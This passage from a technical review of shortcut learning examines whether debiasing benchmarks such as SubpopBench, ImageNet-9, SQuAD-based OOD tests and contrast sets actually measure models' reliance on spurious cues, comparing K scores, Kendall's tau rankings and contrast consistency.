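| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | None |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | Third |
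| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | Third |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | All three |

Animals vs. Plants is a deliberate control. Its groups are photographs from Asia and Europe, and a simple classifier couldn't tell the continents apart, so there is hardly any shortcut to use. It still passes the first two requirements, which shows that unequal groups alone are weak evidence of a shortcut. The thresholds for passing are also informal. MetaShift passes the second requirement with a spread of 2.95, and ImageNetBG fails it with 2.16.

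The failure of ImageNetBG, the variant of ImageNet-9 that failed everything, is not evidence against the score ImageNet-9 was designed around. SubpopBench has no background labels for ImageNetBG, so it uses the nine classes as groups and reports accuracy on the worst class. Xiao and colleagues designed ImageNet-9 around the background gap, which Bell and colleagues did not test.

The missing labels also explain the failure. The training set has 183,006 images, which is nine times 20,334, so the classes are probably equal in size. If so, reweighting by class gives every image the same weight, the two models used to calculate K receive the same training, and K has to be close to zero. Yang and colleagues do report identical scores for reweighting and standard training on ImageNetBG, 76.8% with the same spread between runs. Bell and colleagues have shown that this version is useless for comparing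 debiasing methods, but they have not shown that ImageNet-9 fails to measure reliance on backgrounds.

The verdict on MultiNLI (MNLI) is less reliable for another reason. K depends on the model, and Bell and colleagues say that values from BERT can't be compared with values from an image network. But only one other benchmark in the table uses text, and a slope needs at least two other points, so MultiNLI's −0.04 must depend on comparing BERT values with image-network values. CivilComments passes, but its result has the same problem. The cue in MultiNLI is negation words, so the MultiNLI result has no bearing on word overlap or HANS.

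Citybirds is a check on the method. Bell and colleagues made it with the same program and group sizes as Waterbirds, but used streets and farmland as backgrounds. The two datasets' identical K values are reassuring, but their identical convergent validity scores are less so, because the comparison for each dataset includes a near copy of it, at zero distance in K. If the copies agree closely, as they should, that raises both scores.

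Different methods did best even on these near copies. On Waterbirds, LISA, a method that blends pairs of training images, did best with 87.0%, but its lead over reweighting, at 86.7%, is negligible. On Citybirds, reweighting did best with 90.5%, and LISA was two points behind. Differences of a point or two between leading methods don't hold when the backgrounds change.

### Does the closest benchmark pick the best method?

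Bell and colleagues advise anyone with a new dataset to compute its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that does best there. They tested this advice by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one, including Dollar Street, which contains household photographs grouped by world region. They compared it with using group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and with sampling equally from each group, which had the best average over the valid ones.

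| New dataset | Closest benchmark | Group DRO | Equal sampling | Best method on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
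| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |

The closest-benchmark method gave the best result in five of the eight cases, but this is weak evidence in its favour. On NICO++ it picked equal sampling, so that case is a tie. On Waterbirds it benefited from a benchmark that was nearly a copy of the dataset. It won the other three cases by less than half a point each, but lost almost eight points on MetaShift. Averaged over the eight datasets, equal sampling scored 72.3%, the closest-benchmark method 71.8% and group DRO 71.5%. Equal sampling leads only because of MetaShift, so these eight datasets don't show whether it is better than the closest-benchmark method.

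K also needs group labels, and it degrades when they are wrong. Someone who has such labels could often skip K and compare a few candidate methods directly on the new dataset. K takes less compute, since it needs only two training runs, but it predicts what a direct comparison would measure.

Inferred group labels can make validation scores unreliable for choosing a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an image dataset called Follicles on which the model with the best validation score also did best at test, as long as the validation set had true group labels. When the labels were inferred by SpRAy, a clustering method, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random. SpRAy may have picked up a different correlation from the intended one.

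Yang and colleagues found that, for model selection alone, a simpler substitute is to stop training when accuracy on the worst class peaks. Across six datasets, this gave a worst-group accuracy averaging 1.8 points below the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points for stopping when overall accuracy peaks. On CelebA, the gap was still 5.0 points.

### Comparing OOD scores with measured reliance on shortcuts

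Bell and colleagues could compare benchmarks only with one another. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) uses something closer to an outside standard. It examines extractive question answering, in which a model reads a passage and marks the words that answer a question, because researchers have already documented several shortcuts for this task.

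They took ten models trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for the task, and measured how much each relied on five shortcuts. These are to choose an answer that:

- shares words with the question;
- stands close to the question's words in the passage;
- matches the question's rare words;
- has a typical length;
- is the first name or other item of the right type, such as the first person when the question asks "who".

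For each shortcut, SQuAD's validation questions are split into those that the shortcut solves and those that it doesn't. A model's reliance on the shortcut is measured as the relative drop in its accuracy from the first group to the second.

They then ranked the models by average reliance and, separately, by score on each of five other question-answering datasets. Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair:

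τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In a further experiment, they trained the same network, RoBERTa-Large, on each dataset in turn and measured its average reliance, shown in the last column of the table.

| Test data | τ with low shortcut reliance | Pairs of models in the same order | Reliance after training on this data |
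|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 90% | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 85% | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 55% | 3.2% |

(For TriviaQA, the paper also gives 0.87 in a second table.)

Two of the OOD datasets ordered the models less accurately than the ordinary in-distribution test did, and NaturalQuestions did hardly better than chance. Ten models make only 45 pairs, so the gap between TriviaQA and SQuAD amounts to two or three pairs and means little, while the gap between SQuAD and NaturalQuestions is about 14 pairs. In practice, a bad choice increased reliance only modestly. T5-Large, which scored highest on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, had an average reliance of 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant model.

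The comparison somewhat favours the in-distribution test, because Štefánik and colleagues measured reliance on the same SQuAD questions that supply the in-distribution score. A model that does badly on the harder questions therefore looks worse on both measures. Questions that no shortcut solves may also be harder for other reasons. Neither problem explains why SearchQA and NaturalQuestions differ so much from the other three.

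The test data may contain the same shortcuts, in which case using one would raise the OOD score instead of lowering it. The last column gives evidence that they do, since models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself. But TriviaQA was also the best dataset for ranking models by their reliance, so shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation.

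Štefánik and colleagues suspect that text format affects the scores. SearchQA puts markers between sections of its passages, and NaturalQuestions has references inside them, so a score may mostly reflect how well a model handles unfamiliar text. The individual results fit this explanation. The best ELECTRA model and RoBERTa-Large scored 47.9% and 45.2% on TriviaQA, but 35.9% and 19.1% on SearchQA. The large gap between them on SearchQA probably has little to do with the five shortcuts.

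All of these OOD sets are existing datasets that differ from SQuAD in many ways at once, whereas HANS and VQA-CP were built to change a known cue. The study is therefore a warning about OOD tests in general more than about test sets built that way. It also covers only five known shortcuts, so a model could score well on all of them while relying on another.

### When in-distribution and OOD accuracy rise together

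On many OOD benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Researchers have often welcomed it as a sign that ordinary progress carries over to new data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that it more likely means the benchmark is flawed because its shift doesn't hurt models that use the shortcut.

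Models A (cue only) and B (real feature) from the opening section show how this can happen. Suppose the OOD test lowers the cue's agreement with the label from 95% to 90%. A still beats B, by 90% to 85%, just as it did on the in-distribution test. B ranks first only if agreement falls below 85%. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, states the general condition that the cue's link to the label must reverse or become sufficiently weak.

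Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with chest X-rays. Many training images of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a model can learn to look for the tube. The model will also do well on test images from a new hospital if treated patients there have tubes. But it will fail on the patients who matter most, those not yet diagnosed.

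Salaudeen and colleagues checked datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show accuracy on the line. One WILDS dataset, FMoW, consists of satellite images from around the world. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that FMoW's test images are several years newer than its training images but do not reverse any correlation between region and label. Debiasing can't help much on a test that doesn't penalise the bias, which may also be why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no method that clearly beat standard training on the DomainBed datasets.

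The line relating in-distribution to OOD accuracy is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't hold reliably. *Accuracy on the wrong line* reports experiments on Colored MNIST in which the colour cue was weaker at test than in training. In-distribution and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. On FMoW with noisy labels, stopping training early was enough to make the two rise together again. The pattern therefore depends on label noise and training as well as on the test.

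HANS is a further reason for caution about discarding every benchmark on which scores rise with standard test accuracy, since this could remove some that work. Larger pre-trained models do better on both MNLI and HANS, although HANS clearly penalises reliance on word overlap. These models may simply understand more of the task.

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can also do better on a test set as a whole while doing worse on parts of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such subsets, and reports them in widely used benchmarks, some larger than half the test set. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong,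 to avoid mistaking difficulty for a shortcut.

This partly answers the complaint about misspecified benchmarks, since a test that seems not to penalise shortcuts on average may contain a useful shifted subset that does. But a search through thousands of examples will also find some patterns by chance. A subset is convincing evidence only if models that were not used to choose it show the same pattern, and if people can say what its examples have in common.

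### Contrast sets

A more direct way to find out what a model uses is to change one thing in an example and see whether the model's answer changes as it should. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed doing this for ordinary test sets. A dataset's creators make small edits to some of its test examples, usually so that the correct answer changes. Each original and its edited versions form a contrast set.

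One of their examples comes from NLVR2, in which a model must say whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The original sentence says, correctly, that two similarly coloured and similarly posed chow dogs are face to face in one image. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three", or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored" makes it false. Keeping the sentence but swapping in a slightly different photograph also makes it false. Most of the words and most of the picture stay the same, so most of the cues that a model might have learned to exploit do too.

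The main score is contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every version right. It separates the three models from the opening section better than a balanced test, on which A, C and random guessing all score 50%. Suppose each set has one original and one edited version with opposite labels, and the edit doesn't change the cue. Models A and C each give the same answer to both versions, so they always get one wrong and their consistency is 0%. Random guessing scores 25%. Model B, if its errors are independent, scores 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%.

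Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten language datasets and found accuracy up to 25% lower than on the original tests. They estimate that, for many datasets, one person can produce roughly 1,000 edited examples in about a week. The method doesn't require group labels, a named shortcut or any knowledge of the training data. Each edited example also has its own original as a control, which avoids a weakness in the question-answering study, where different questions were compared with each other.

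Contrast sets, like the paired photographs of VQA v2, test whether a model responds to a change that alters the correct answer. ImageNet-9 keeps the object and label and changes the background, so its background gap shows whether a model responds to a change that should not affect its answer. A model could pass either test and fail the other.

The edits don't always hold the cue fixed. In one film review, Gardner and colleagues changed "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" to "creates a deep connection", and "copious" gags to "hilarious" ones. A model that only counts positive and negative words could get both versions right. A low consistency score shows that a model missed the change, but not which cue misled it.

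Gardner and colleagues avoided adversarial filtering by choosing the edits without a model's help. They also recommend that dataset designers write contrast sets before release, since later ones may reflect existing models' known errors. But people also have editing habits, and if most edits insert "not" or swap a number, a model trained on similar examples could learn to recognise edited text. Gardner and colleagues therefore don't supply contrast sets for training.

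Consistency is also hard to compare across datasets, because it falls as more edited versions of each example are added. With three edited versions instead of one, model B's score drops from 72% to 52% although the model hasn't changed. A failure shows that the model gets something wrong near that example, but a perfect score doesn't rule out such errors, because nobody can write every possible edit.
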